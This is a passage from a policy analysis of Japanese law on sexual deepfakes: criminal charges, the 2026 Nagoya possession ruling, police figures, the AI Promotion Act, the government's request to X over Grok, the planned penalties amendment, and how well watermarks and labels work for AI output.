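Suppose a student in Tokyo copies a photograph of a 20-year-old classmate from her Instagram account, uses an app to make a nude picture with her face, and posts it in an online group with 300 members. Prosecutors have four laws to choose from.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Display of obscene material | The image is obscene, and the defendant displayed it publicly or distributed it | 2 years or 2.5 million yen (about $16,000) |
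| Defamation | The defendant publicly alleged something that harms an identifiable person's reputation, and the victim filed a complaint | 3 years or 500,000 yen |
| Private sexual images | The image is a sexual photograph or film of an identifiable person, the defendant shared it publicly without consent, and the victim filed a complaint | 3 years or 500,000 yen |
| Child sexual abuse images | The image shows a real child under 18 in a sexual way, and the defendant kept or shared it | 1 year or 1 million yen for keeping, 5 years or 5 million yen for sharing publicly |

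The obscenity charge usually depends on whether genitals are visible, which is why commercial pornography in Japan blurs them. A blurred or topless picture of Haruka might therefore be legal under this law, however much it humiliated her. The offence protects public morals, so her consent is irrelevant. Prosecutors also don't need to show that the woman in a picture exists, so the doubt that led to the acquittal in Goyang, South Korea, would not help a defendant in Japan.

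Defamation is closer to the harm Haruka suffered, since a realistic nude implies that she posed for it. But the charge is weaker if the student wrote "made with AI" under the picture, because viewers then know she didn't pose. A label like the one China requires could therefore help a Japanese defendant, although the picture might embarrass Haruka just as much. She must also know about the picture before she can complain, and such images often spread long before victims learn that they exist, according to Tokyo Weekender, an English-language magazine.

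Japan passed its law on private sexual images in 2014 to combat revenge pornography. The law covers images of a person whom somebody photographed or filmed, so on the most natural reading it excludes deepfakes like Haruka's picture, in which the app invented the body. Kiuchi nevertheless named the law among those that police could use.

If Haruka were 17, prosecutors could charge the student even if he had never posted the image, because the law on child sexual abuse images is the only one of the four that punishes possession. They would have to show that a deepfake counts as an image of a real child, and until June 2026 no court had ruled on that in a possession case.

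### The Nagoya judgment

The defendant taught at a municipal elementary school in Nagoya and belonged to a group of seven elementary and junior high school teachers who allegedly shared secretly filmed images of girls on social media. He sent another member photographs of two pupils that he had found stored at his school, and that member used an AI image-editing site to turn the photographs into nudes. Prosecutors indicted him on 5 December 2025 for possessing two of the resulting images at his home that March, according to The Star's *Ex-teacher indicted for possessing deepfake child pornography in Japan*, a reprint of a Yomiuri Shimbun report.

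Earlier cases rested on the assumption that the law protects real children, so the law was hard to apply to generated images. Police in Aichi prefecture dealt with this by identifying the two pupils from the faces in the pictures.

On 4 June 2026 the Nagoya District Court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison; prosecutors had sought six. The judge, Takaaki Matsumoto, accepted that someone had made the images from photographs of pupils. The ruling was the first in Japan to apply the law to possession of AI-generated sexual deepfakes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn*.

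The length of the sentence is weak evidence of how seriously courts will treat deepfakes, because possession for personal use carries at most a year and his other offences must account for most of it. He was also on trial for breaking the law against secretly filming people in sexual situations and for sharing images of minors in the group chat. A software-written summary of 中日新聞's *教員グループの盗撮画像共有事件、名古屋市立小学校の元教員に3年6月の実刑判決 名古屋地裁* (2026) adds non-consensual indecency, which covers sexual touching. In April the same court had given the group's founder two and a half years for sharing child sexual abuse images. Jiji Press' *Ex-Teacher Who Founded Child Porn Sharing Group Gets 30 Months* reports that the founder told the court he saw no risk of a leak because the group consisted only of seven teachers.

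### Earlier rulings on computer graphics

The Nagoya court built on a case that began well before generative AI. In 2009 a graphic designer from Gifu made pictures of naked girls with image-editing software, which he later sold online to three people for a total of 4,410 yen (about $50). He insisted that they showed an imaginary character, but prosecutors argued that all 34 pictures in his two collections reproduced photographs of real girls from published books, according to legal scholar 上田's note on the case, *コンピュータグラフィックス（CG）で作成した画像に係る記録媒体が「児童ポルノ」に該当するとされた事例*.

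In 2016 the Tokyo District Court found that only three of the 34 images broke the law. The judge described the images as nearly identical to the original photographs and gave the designer a suspended one-year sentence and a fine of 300,000 yen, The Japan Times reported.

In 2020, the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the defendant's final appeal in *2017 (A) 242*, holding that the law covers only images of real children. The defence had also argued that the person pictured must have been under 18 when the defendant made the image. The girls had long been adults by 2009, since the photographs came from books first published between 1982 and 1984, but the court rejected the argument. Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi explained in a concurring opinion that a child's interest in not being sexually exploited still deserves protection after she turns 18.

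The Nagoya ruling goes further than this case. The designer copied photographs of children who really had been naked. The Nagoya pupils apparently had not, and the software generated their bodies. Yamaguchi described two harms, the recording of a real child's sexual image and its exposure to other people. A deepfake made from an ordinary school photograph involves only the second. That harm is a good reason to punish sharing a deepfake, but a weaker reason to punish keeping one that nobody else has seen. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, so a higher court could still take a narrower view.

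Masaki Ueda of Kanagawa University, who wrote the note on the 2016 ruling, told the Yomiuri that applying the law to such images would help protect real children. He also warned that it could blur the line between creative works and abuse images, and suggested requiring the generated face to be identical to the one in the original image. A small change to the nose or jaw would defeat that test, even if classmates still recognised the child. Asking whether people who know the child would recognise her would protect artists almost as well.

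Japan's child pornography law does not cover images of wholly invented children because of the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling. Someone who generates realistic abuse images of such a child can legally keep them, but risks an obscenity charge for publishing them. South Korea's law on minors, by contrast, also covers depictions of people who are clearly recognisable as minors.

Image generators complicate this, because a model may have learned to draw an "invented" child from thousands of photographs of real children. In April 2025 The Japan Times described a legal grey zone in which people whose photographs had been used as training data had no clear remedy. The Nagoya judgment does not help them, because police can't match an image blended from thousands of faces to one child.

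### Cases with adult victims

In October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 31-year-old man from Akita, in northern Japan, who had allegedly sold about 20,000 sexual images of 262 women, including actresses, television personalities and pop idols. He had learned to use free software from online articles and videos. He told police that he wanted pocket money and help with a student loan. Subscribers paid a monthly fee, and those on the premium plan could request particular celebrities and poses. He earned 1.2 million yen (about $8,000) in a year, according to SCMP's *Japan arrests man in first AI porn case*.

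Police arrested him on suspicion of displaying obscene images of three actresses on three occasions. The allegation did not cover the other 259 women he depicted, and the maximum sentence is two years regardless of the number of women. The outcome of the case is unclear. Tokyo Weekender mentions another man whom police accused of selling more than 500,000 AI-generated sexual images of celebrities.

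A case from August 2026 shows how much depends on the victim's age. Tokyo police arrested a 32-year-old company employee from Himeji for allegedly making about 300 nude images of female athletes, some as young as 12, and posting roughly a third of the images. According to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*, more than 1,000 people had access to the online community where he shared them. Police also referred a 17-year-old member to prosecutors for requesting images.

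The authorities are using the law on child sexual abuse images for victims who are still minors, but they are using defamation for a woman now in her forties, even though her deepfake was made from a photograph taken in her first year of junior high school. This is puzzling, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the child sexual abuse images law can apply even if the person shown is no longer a minor when the defendant makes the image. A prosecutor could argue that the deepfake shows her as the child she was in the photograph.

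### Police figures for victims under 18

The National Police Agency first published figures on sexual deepfakes of minors in December 2025. The figures cover cases known to police in which someone used generative AI or similar tools to make sexual images of a person under 18.

| Period | Cases | Junior high school | High school | Elementary school | Other or unknown | Made by schoolmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
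| January–September 2025 | 79 | 41 | 25 | 4 | 9 | 53% |
| All of 2025 | 114 | 66 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 65 cases (57%) |
| January–June 2026 | 123 | 79 | 38 | 3 | 3 | 83 cases (67%) |

The nine-month figures come from Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* (2025), the annual ones from a National Police Agency release, and the latest from Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). Police counted 110 cases in 2024 and 60 in the first half of 2025, so the half-yearly rate was almost flat for a year and then doubled.

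Better and easier tools probably explain part of the rise, but publicity may also have contributed. The agency planned flyers and school lectures when it released its first figures, and by February 2026 the Cabinet Office (内閣府) had joined the police and two other bodies in issuing a leaflet for pupils. Such a campaign can prompt victims and schools to report cases they would once have handled privately or not at all. The total also leaves out cases in which pupils were too ashamed to tell an adult.

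Police often can't establish how someone made an image. In 2025 they confirmed the use of generative AI in 24 of the 114 cases and of an image-editing app in two. In the first half of 2026 they confirmed the use of one or the other in 38 of 123 cases, 秋山 reports.

In one case, a junior high school boy turned a girl's social media photographs into nudes and sold them to other boys. In another, a high school boy paid an adult to make sexual images of a girl and agreed that the man could publish them. An unknown blackmailer altered a boy's photograph and demanded electronic money. A male childcare worker photographed girls at his centre, combined the pictures with a naked woman's body and kept the results. Asia News Network's *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers* describes an elementary school boy who posted a fake nude of an older girl from his sports class in a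 group chat and told police that he liked her.

### Why so few cases lead to charges

Police handled 79 sexual deepfake cases from January to September 2025. They arrested four people or referred them to prosecutors, and took six minors into custody, on allegations of defamation or displaying obscene images. Police handled 123 cases in the first half of 2026 and had referred only two people to prosecutors by the end of June.

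These numbers aren't a clearance rate. A case in the Japanese figures is a report that police dealt with, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Investigations that began in May or June had little time to reach prosecutors. Children under 14 have no criminal liability in Japan, so many junior high school pupils can't be charged. Police also settle some cases with guidance or a warning.

Japanese police caught 1,256 people for offences involving child sexual abuse images in 2025, 718 of them teenagers, so they do pursue young suspects when the law is clear. 秋山 attributes the small number of referrals in deepfake cases to unclear law, because police may identify the person who made an image but have no suitable charge if he did not publish it.

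The Nagoya judgment should make this easier when the victim is a minor. Police could now treat the childcare worker's composites as illegal to possess, without having to prove that he showed them to anyone. The judgment came less than four weeks before the end of the latest reporting period, so the figures for the second half of 2026 will be the first good evidence of whether referrals rise and which law police use.

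### Local fines and civil claims

Tottori, a prefecture in western Japan, fines residents who create or distribute AI-altered sexual images of real minors, according to Tokyo Weekender. Its rule covers creation, which the national laws mostly do not. But national law caps the penalties a prefecture can set at two years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen. The rule also does little for a minor in Tottori if the person who made the images lives in another prefecture, and it does not protect adults.

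Victims of any age can sue. A Justice Ministry panel, set up in April 2026 to study civil liability for AI fakes, concluded in a draft that making and publishing sexual images of real people with generative AI is "highly likely" to infringe their rights. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan ministry panel says voices ‘legally protected’ from AI-assisted misuse* (2026) reported the draft in July, when the panel hoped to publish its guidelines as early as August. The guidelines give the panel's interpretation of existing rights and create no new ones, so courts can disagree.

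Most of the draft concerns voices, which no Japanese statute or precedent explicitly protects. The panel would extend the right of publicity to them. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 2012, and it gives celebrities control over the commercial use of their names and faces. A voice that only resembles the original could infringe the right. Someone who generates a singer's voice performing another artist's song and posts the result could be liable even without earning money, if they gained followers and harmed the singer's business. An AI service could be liable if it advertised its ability to imitate particular voice actors. Human impressionists would not be liable as long as audiences did not mistake them for the real person.

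The scale of the problem explains the interest. The Japan Publicity Right Protection Organization, whose members are mainly large talent agencies, counted more than 40,000 suspected unauthorised images and videos of celebrities in two months of 2025, and estimated the losses at 2 billion to 4.5 billion yen (roughly $13 million to $30 million). The agencies stand to gain financially from a high estimate. The right of publicity protects famous people far better than schoolgirls, whose faces have no market value. A victim like Haruka would have to rely on her rights over her likeness and dignity, and pay for a lawsuit against another student.

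### The case for a new offence

Japan had no national law specifically against sexual deepfakes in August 2026, and no bill to create one appears to have reached parliament by early December. The strongest reason to pass one is that existing laws depend on whether the victim's genitals are visible or whether viewers believe she posed, which matter less than whether she agreed. A dedicated offence could be based on consent, as in England and Wales, where it is now a crime to make or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that some of these newer offences do not require prosecutors to prove a motive.

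A new offence would also make the law easier to explain to children. At present the government can tell pupils only that their use of AI "might be a crime", as it does in the title of its leaflet. The new offence would remove the main selling point of services like FaceSwitch, whose customers can currently assume that private use is legal.

Those who prefer to adapt existing law can point to Nagoya, where an old statute was flexible enough to cover a new technique. They can also argue that a broad offence would mostly affect teenagers, since schoolmates made two-thirds of the images in the latest figures. Detecting private creation would mean searching phones, often because of a classmate's accusation. Ueda's concern about creative works also applies, especially if parliament copied the South Korean bill on fictional people.

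Japan could close much of the gap by amending its law on private sexual images to cover generated images in which viewers can recognise a real person. Prosecutors could then charge the student who posted Haruka's picture without arguing about obscenity or reputation. The amendment would fit Bailie's observation that countries tend to shape new offences to match the rest of their criminal law. It would leave private creation legal. For an offence of creation, England offers a better model than South Korea, because only England's lower courts try the offence and their sentencing powers are limited. South Korea's seven-year maximum would be hard to justify for a 14-year-old who made one picture and deleted it.

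## Japan's AI law and the plan to add penalties

A new offence would apply to people who make sexual deepfakes, but not to the companies that supply the tools. Japan's AI law covers those companies, and lets the government question and advise them but not issue orders or fines.

### A law written to promote AI

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, mainly to get Japan to develop and use more AI. Under Article 1, the law's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. An official summary on Japanese Law Translation, a government site, gives two reasons for the law: Japan was lagging behind in AI, and many citizens were worried about it.

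The government's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 gave far more money to development than to governance. According to White & Case, it totaled 502.7 billion yen, with 455.9 billion for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI and 1.1 billion (about $7 million), or roughly 0.2% of the total, for AI governance.

According to One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only one of the Act's 28 articles effectively addresses companies. That article, Article 7, covers businesses that use AI or offer products built on it. In the official English translation, these businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and citizens need only "endeavor" to do so. The Act sets no penalty for refusing.

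The government adopted one set of guidelines in December 2025 to supply detail under the Act. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains that they neither define the "appropriateness" they ask for nor set binding standards. Each company chooses measures that suit its own circumstances. The guidelines also cover foreign companies that provide AI services in Japan, but following them is voluntary for everyone.

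### What Article 16 allows

Article 16 is the government's main tool for dealing with individual companies. Officials gather information about how people develop and use AI, then analyse cases in which someone infringed people's rights by using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way. Based on the results, they can give companies, research institutes and others guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures".

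If the Cabinet Office, which oversees the law, looked into FaceSwitch, the service that puts a customer's chosen face into pornographic videos, it could ask the operator how many people had used the service and whether anyone checked that the women shown had agreed. It could then advise the operator to require proof of consent. If the operator ignored the questions and the advice, officials could do nothing more under Article 16. The operator would arguably have breached its duty to cooperate under Article 7, but the law sets no penalty for that.

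Article 16 was also the power Minoru Kiuchi had in mind when he told parliament in May 2025 that the government could investigate the harder sexual deepfake cases. As quoted by 国会まるごとナビ, he went slightly further than the Act, speaking of cases in which people's rights might be infringed, whereas Article 16 refers to infringements that have already happened. The difference matters for an image generator, because the best time to ask about its safeguards is before customers have used it to make fake nude images of thousands of people. Kiuchi set no time limit for helping a victim, and no test for when repeated problems would justify a new law.

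### The request to X over Grok

The first known test of this approach on sexual deepfakes came in January 2026. People were using X's AI tool, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and sexualised fakes spread widely on the social network. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, then minister for AI strategy, spoke to reporters after the government disclosed that it had asked X to act.

The request came from the Cabinet Office, which was worried about how easily people could create and spread such images. Officials also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, and said they might issue guidance under the AI law if they saw no improvement, according to *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), a Kyodo News report carried by Malaysia's news agency, Bernama. X would have been free to decline that guidance too.

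X replied that it removes serious violations, including child sexual abuse material and "non-consensual nudity". This covers posts that already exist, but the Cabinet Office had also raised a problem with the tool that made them.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X probably acted mostly because of pressure from other countries. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Japan disclosed its request two days after X's announcement, although officials may have sent it earlier. Japan is commercially important to X, which reportedly has tens of millions of users there, but the AI law gives the government no way to block the platform.

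The government does not appear to have followed up with formal guidance to X, perhaps because officials were satisfied. But neither X's plan nor an official assessment of it seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether X answered the Cabinet Office's questions or the office stopped pursuing them.

The government had used the same method in 2025, when it asked OpenAI for improvements after Sora, OpenAI's video generator, produced clips closely resembling Japanese anime. Members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) were still complaining in April 2026 that foreign AI services copied anime and manga characters.

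### Companies that did not cooperate

In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI law acknowledged in its draft conclusions that some operators had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16. It gave no figures. 日本時事新聞, which quotes the passage, notes that it does not identify the operators or the investigations, so the passage is not evidence about Grok or about sexual deepfakes in general.

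Officials have to base their guidance under Article 16 on what they find, so a company that withholds information also leaves them little to advise on. Refusals would similarly weaken a general survey of how image generators prevent sexual deepfakes, because companies with poor safeguards have the most reason not to answer.

The working group had discussed this at its first meeting, on 28 October. According to 日本時事新聞, whose report draws on minutes that omit the speakers' names, one member thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that some disclosure might now have to be compulsory. Another opinion, on the gap in Kiuchi's answer, was that because Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have been infringed, it is unclear whether officials can ask for reports when harm is only likely.

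### What the platform law offers victims

Haruka, the student in the earlier example whose classmate posted a fake nude of her, might get more help from a law on platforms that took effect in April 2025. The legal publisher Chambers calls it the Information Circulation Platform Countermeasures Act, and a factsheet by Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, 2025) lists it under a longer title about infringements of rights online. According to Chambers, the law requires large platforms to improve how they handle requests to delete harmful or infringing content and to be more open about their moderation.

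A large platform must provide a way to submit requests and normally tell the person within seven days whether it will delete the post. The first companies the government designated were Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X. Haruka would therefore get an answer, but the platform could refuse to delete the post. The law covers only posts meant for the general public, so it would probably not apply to her classmate's 300-member group if the group was closed to outsiders.

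Designated platforms must publish yearly information on how they handle requests, but there appears to be no count of the sexual deepfakes they have deleted under the law. Such a count would be more useful alongside the number of requests the platforms refused and how long the deleted images had stayed online.

This law has sanctions that the AI law lacks. The communications ministry can recommend that a platform correct a breach, then order it to do so. A company that defies the order can be fined up to 100 million yen. The government now plans to add the same steps to the AI law, though for different harms.

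### The amendment outlined in November 2026

The review moved quickly. The cabinet adopted the second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, promising an "active and constant" review of the AI law and related rules, according to One Asia Lawyers. The working group first met three months later. Its seven members include law professors, two practising lawyers and the chief executive of an AI company, and George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it. The group saw a first draft on 11 November and a fuller one on 18 November, and a government panel outlined the bill on 27 November.

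The working group divided AI systems into highly capable ones and the rest, and risks into specified ones and the rest. Members proposed new binding rules only for specified risks from highly capable systems. The specified risks are the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by a model that causes serious disruption.

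Providers would have to take safety measures against these risks and report serious incidents. According to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese site IT Home on 29 November, companies would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent their models from accidentally breaking into other companies' servers. The bill would not penalise people who only use AI.

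If officials found a provider's measures to meet these duties inadequate, they would first recommend changes, then order them, and penalise the provider only if it defied the order. Companies that ignored a demand for information could also face a penalty. The draft of 18 November called these penalties "indirect" and rejected direct ones for developing or using AI. The working group had considered emergency orders and immediate punishment where people's safety was at stake. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company that omits required labels is similarly fined only if it disobeys a corrective order.

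| | Article 16, in force now | Outlined amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Harms covered | Infringements of people's rights, including sexual deepfakes | Cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and unexpected model behaviour |
| Information | Officials can ask | Companies must report serious incidents and answer officials |
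| Corrections | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order |
| If the company refuses | No consequence | A penalty |

The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, gives maximums of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and a year in prison for individuals. Neither Jiji Press nor Kyodo's 29 November report gave amounts, and the 18 November draft did not specify them. The figures are plausible because they match the maximum penalties for defying an order under the platform law, but an official text may set different ones.

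If the figure is right, the fine would be small by international standards. According to the working group's papers, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The papers put the maximum civil penalty under laws in California and other US states at $1 million. A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay any of the fixed sums. Faisal also mentions on-site inspections and the power to name companies that disobey, which might worry a large developer more.

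The plan would cover foreign companies whose services are used to a certain extent in Japan. Jiji Press reports that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. It would mostly exclude Japanese businesses that build services on those companies' models, because the working group thought the company supplying the model should handle safety.

Officials still have to decide how capable a model must be before the duties apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the US state laws cited by the working group start at 10²⁶. One member objected to relying on such a threshold alone, because developers will need less computing power over time to reach the same ability. The member wanted to test what models can do as well. The AI Safety Institute already evaluates models, and the bill would expand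 its role.

The government wants to finalise the bill early. Faisal expects it to reach parliament during the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

### Why sexual deepfakes stay outside the bill

The 18 November draft rejected a single law for all AI risks and left all but the specified problems to existing laws and guidelines. Sexual deepfakes would therefore stay under Article 16 and the criminal laws that police already use.

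The plan could produce an odd result if the Grok episode happened again. Grok's provider could well be covered, given how many people use X in Japan. If Grok explained how to break into a hospital's computers, the government could demand information, order a correction and seek a penalty if the company refused, but it could only offer advice if Grok altered photos of people to undress them.

The working group drew the line there because it wanted to add binding duties only where existing law could not deal with a danger, and it considered that criminal law and industry-specific laws already covered much of what users do wrong. This reasoning is fairly convincing for fraud or defamation but less so for sexual deepfakes. Keeping a sexual deepfake of an adult is probably legal in Japan, and police struggle to find a suitable charge even for some that people share. Posting the images may be a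 crime, but none of the criminal laws that police use requires the company behind the tool to block requests for them.

Officials are also revising the guidelines for businesses, which two ministries issue. Another working group has been reviewing the list of AI risks in those guidelines. It met three times between August and October 2026, and moved from a draft list of risks to a draft classification and a statement of basic principles. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that the materials officials prepared for all three meetings are closed to the public. Companies will be free to ignore the new list, even if it gives sexual deepfakes a prominent place.

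### How the case for penalties changed

In April 2026 the argument for penalties was largely about deepfakes and copying. The LDP's panel on AI and Web3 urged the government to study penalties for businesses that ignored requests for reports or information, according to UPI's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026). The panel also wanted operators to explain what safeguards they had, how they handled training data and what they had done to correct problems. Its most specific complaints were about anime and manga characters, which have a large industry to defend them.

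By November the government's plan included the penalty for refusing to answer, but the reasons given for it had changed to cyberattacks, weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. Earlier that month, another Kyodo report relayed by IT Home said the purpose was to let the government act against malicious companies that refuse to talk to it. The LDP's emphasis may have shifted as well. 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), which the same panel published in May, has a section on moving from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust".

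Defenders of the lighter approach argue that Japan already lags in AI, and that a company that can't tell whether a rule applies to it may abandon a harmless product. One working group member warned against trying to solve every problem with AI legislation. Their other main argument is that voluntary rules still influence companies. The law firm One Asia Lawyers tells its clients that they still need to act despite the lack of penalties, because the guidelines set the standard of conduct in practice.

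The argument about influence is strongest for companies with lawyers, investors and a reputation in Japan. It hardly applies to FaceSwitch, whose whole business is the conduct a guideline would discourage. The working group's finding on non-cooperation weakens the argument further, although the finding may concern only a few companies.

On 11 November the government heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions (the telecoms company SoftBank's AI subsidiary), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana AI and OpenAI kept their presentations private. 日本時事新聞 describes three of the other four.

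Anthropic went furthest in support of binding rules. It said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and backed clear rules and government supervision for the most advanced models, including compulsory reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted a single evaluation and a single report to satisfy several countries. Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before a service launches, and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in the country. Under that limit, developers would not have to report problems that arose during testing.

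SB Intuitions was worried about trade secrets. It also argued that if Japan couldn't enforce its rules on services run from abroad, the burden would fall unfairly on domestic companies that obeyed. Google asked for safety standards to apply regardless of a company's size or home country, and whether or not its models are open-weight. The outline met several of these requests, including coverage of foreign services, protection for trade secrets and fewer duplicate reports. Open-weight models remain a problem because, as a working group member pointed out, officials may not know who developed them.

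None of the proposals that 日本時事新聞 describes dealt with sexual deepfakes. The bill would require models to refuse requests related to weapons, and refusal is also the obvious safeguard against using them to undress people in photographs. Parliament could add sexual deepfakes to the specified risks, which would give Grok's provider a duty to prevent them. But the bill covers only highly capable models, and face-swapping services can do harm with much weaker ones.

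The LDP panel's April proposal would suit sexual deepfakes better. Parliament could make it an offence for any AI service, however simple, to ignore a request for information under Article 16. Companies would have little reason to fear breaking the rule by accident, because each would know when it had received a request. Under such a rule, the Cabinet Office could have required X to explain how Grok's safeguards worked, and could have sent the request to X's office in Japan. The rule would be harder to enforce against FaceSwitch if its operators stayed anonymous or had no assets in Japan.

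## What the record suggests for the outputs of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can draft contracts, write software and book flights as well as make pictures and video. Most enforcement in China, South Korea and Japan has concerned fake images, voices and video, so its lessons apply directly to only some of what these models do. Governments have six main options: require labels at the source, make models refuse certain requests, make platforms look for AI content, punish users, require registration and logs, or make developers report problems.

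### Which outputs can carry a label

People usually copy an image, recording or video as a whole file, so a developer can mark it in the metadata. The file also holds enough data for the developer to hide a signal in the content itself that nobody notices. Text is harder to mark, because a copied paragraph has no metadata.

A developer can mark text by slightly favouring some words over others, in a pattern that a detector recognises. In October 2026, OpenAI announced such a watermark for text that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex produce in the EU, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words* (Rijo, 2026). The detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words), with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text. Once someone has changed a quarter of the words, it catches only 17%.

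A student could make those changes in a few minutes. A university that ran the detector on 5,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 50 of them. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first. These numbers support the CAC's decision not to require hidden signals in text.

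Labels suit software even less, because users need to know whether a program is safe, and a note that AI wrote it does not show that. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt source code from marking, along with messages that only machines read.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, raise a different problem because some of their actions leave nothing to label. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to deal with a late delivery, it might email the supplier, cancel the order on a website and pay another firm. The email could carry a mark, but the cancellation and the payment are not files. The Commission's guidelines accordingly require marks on text that an agent writes for people, but not on its browser actions. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), agents must also disclose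 that they are AI and for whom they are acting. This disclosure would help the supplier more than a watermark in the email.

| Output | Where a mark can go | How people lose it | Other rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Metadata, pixels, a visible caption | Cropping, screenshots, software that rebuilds the picture | Refusal, for sexual images of real people |
| Audio | Metadata, the sound itself, a spoken notice | Trimming, converting the file | Consent rules for cloned voices |
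| Text | Choice of words | Rewriting | A notice inside the chatbot |
| Source code | Comments, but the EU requires no mark | Deleting the comments | Refusal, for dangerous requests |
| Agents' actions | Nowhere | Not applicable | Disclosure to the people affected, logs |

The rows on images, audio and video draw on enforcement in China. The rows on code and agents are extrapolation, although Rednote's ban on AI-run accounts is a partial precedent because it targets the account rather than each post.

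### How the main developers mark their output

Large Western developers increasingly combine signed metadata with a watermark in the content. The signed metadata follows C2PA, an open standard. Software attaches a record of how someone made or edited a file and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check whether the record has changed. China's standard makes such a signature optional, so a C2PA record is harder to forge than a typical Chinese hidden label, but just as easy to remove.

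SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is a signal in the pixels of images and video or in the frequencies of sound. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024. It announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID to images in May 2026, and it extended the watermark to audio in July. OpenAI reasons that C2PA records can hold more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia among Google's other partners.

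Marking and detection both remain patchy. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites an audit in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-type labels. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 6 October 2026, but it recognises marks from only four companies (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026). These are Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026). The detector would presumably not flag a clip from ByteDance's Jimeng, which has its own watermark.

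Google's own researchers reported in 2025 on a version of the SynthID watermark for outside partners. Under the worst alterations they tried, their detector found 99.72% of marked images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method found 83.37%.

Watermarks that anyone can use did less well in a broader test. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) combined them with fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from an image and looks up in a registry. At least one of the two methods recovered the history of 69% of altered copies. The test covered ordinary changes such as compression and cropping, as well as some deliberate attacks on fingerprints. The three researchers work for a technology company. They did not test SynthID, so the two results are not directly comparable.

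### Whether labels change what people believe

Even a mark that survives is useful only if it affects how people respond. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

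Labels seem less effective at reducing the influence of arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI expert had written the message, others that a human expert had, and a third group nothing. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift or people's willingness to share the messages, although about 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

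Video may be even harder to discount. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake confession and warned some of them that it was a deepfake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. A visible label on a deepfake of a politician taking a bribe might therefore reduce the damage without undoing it.

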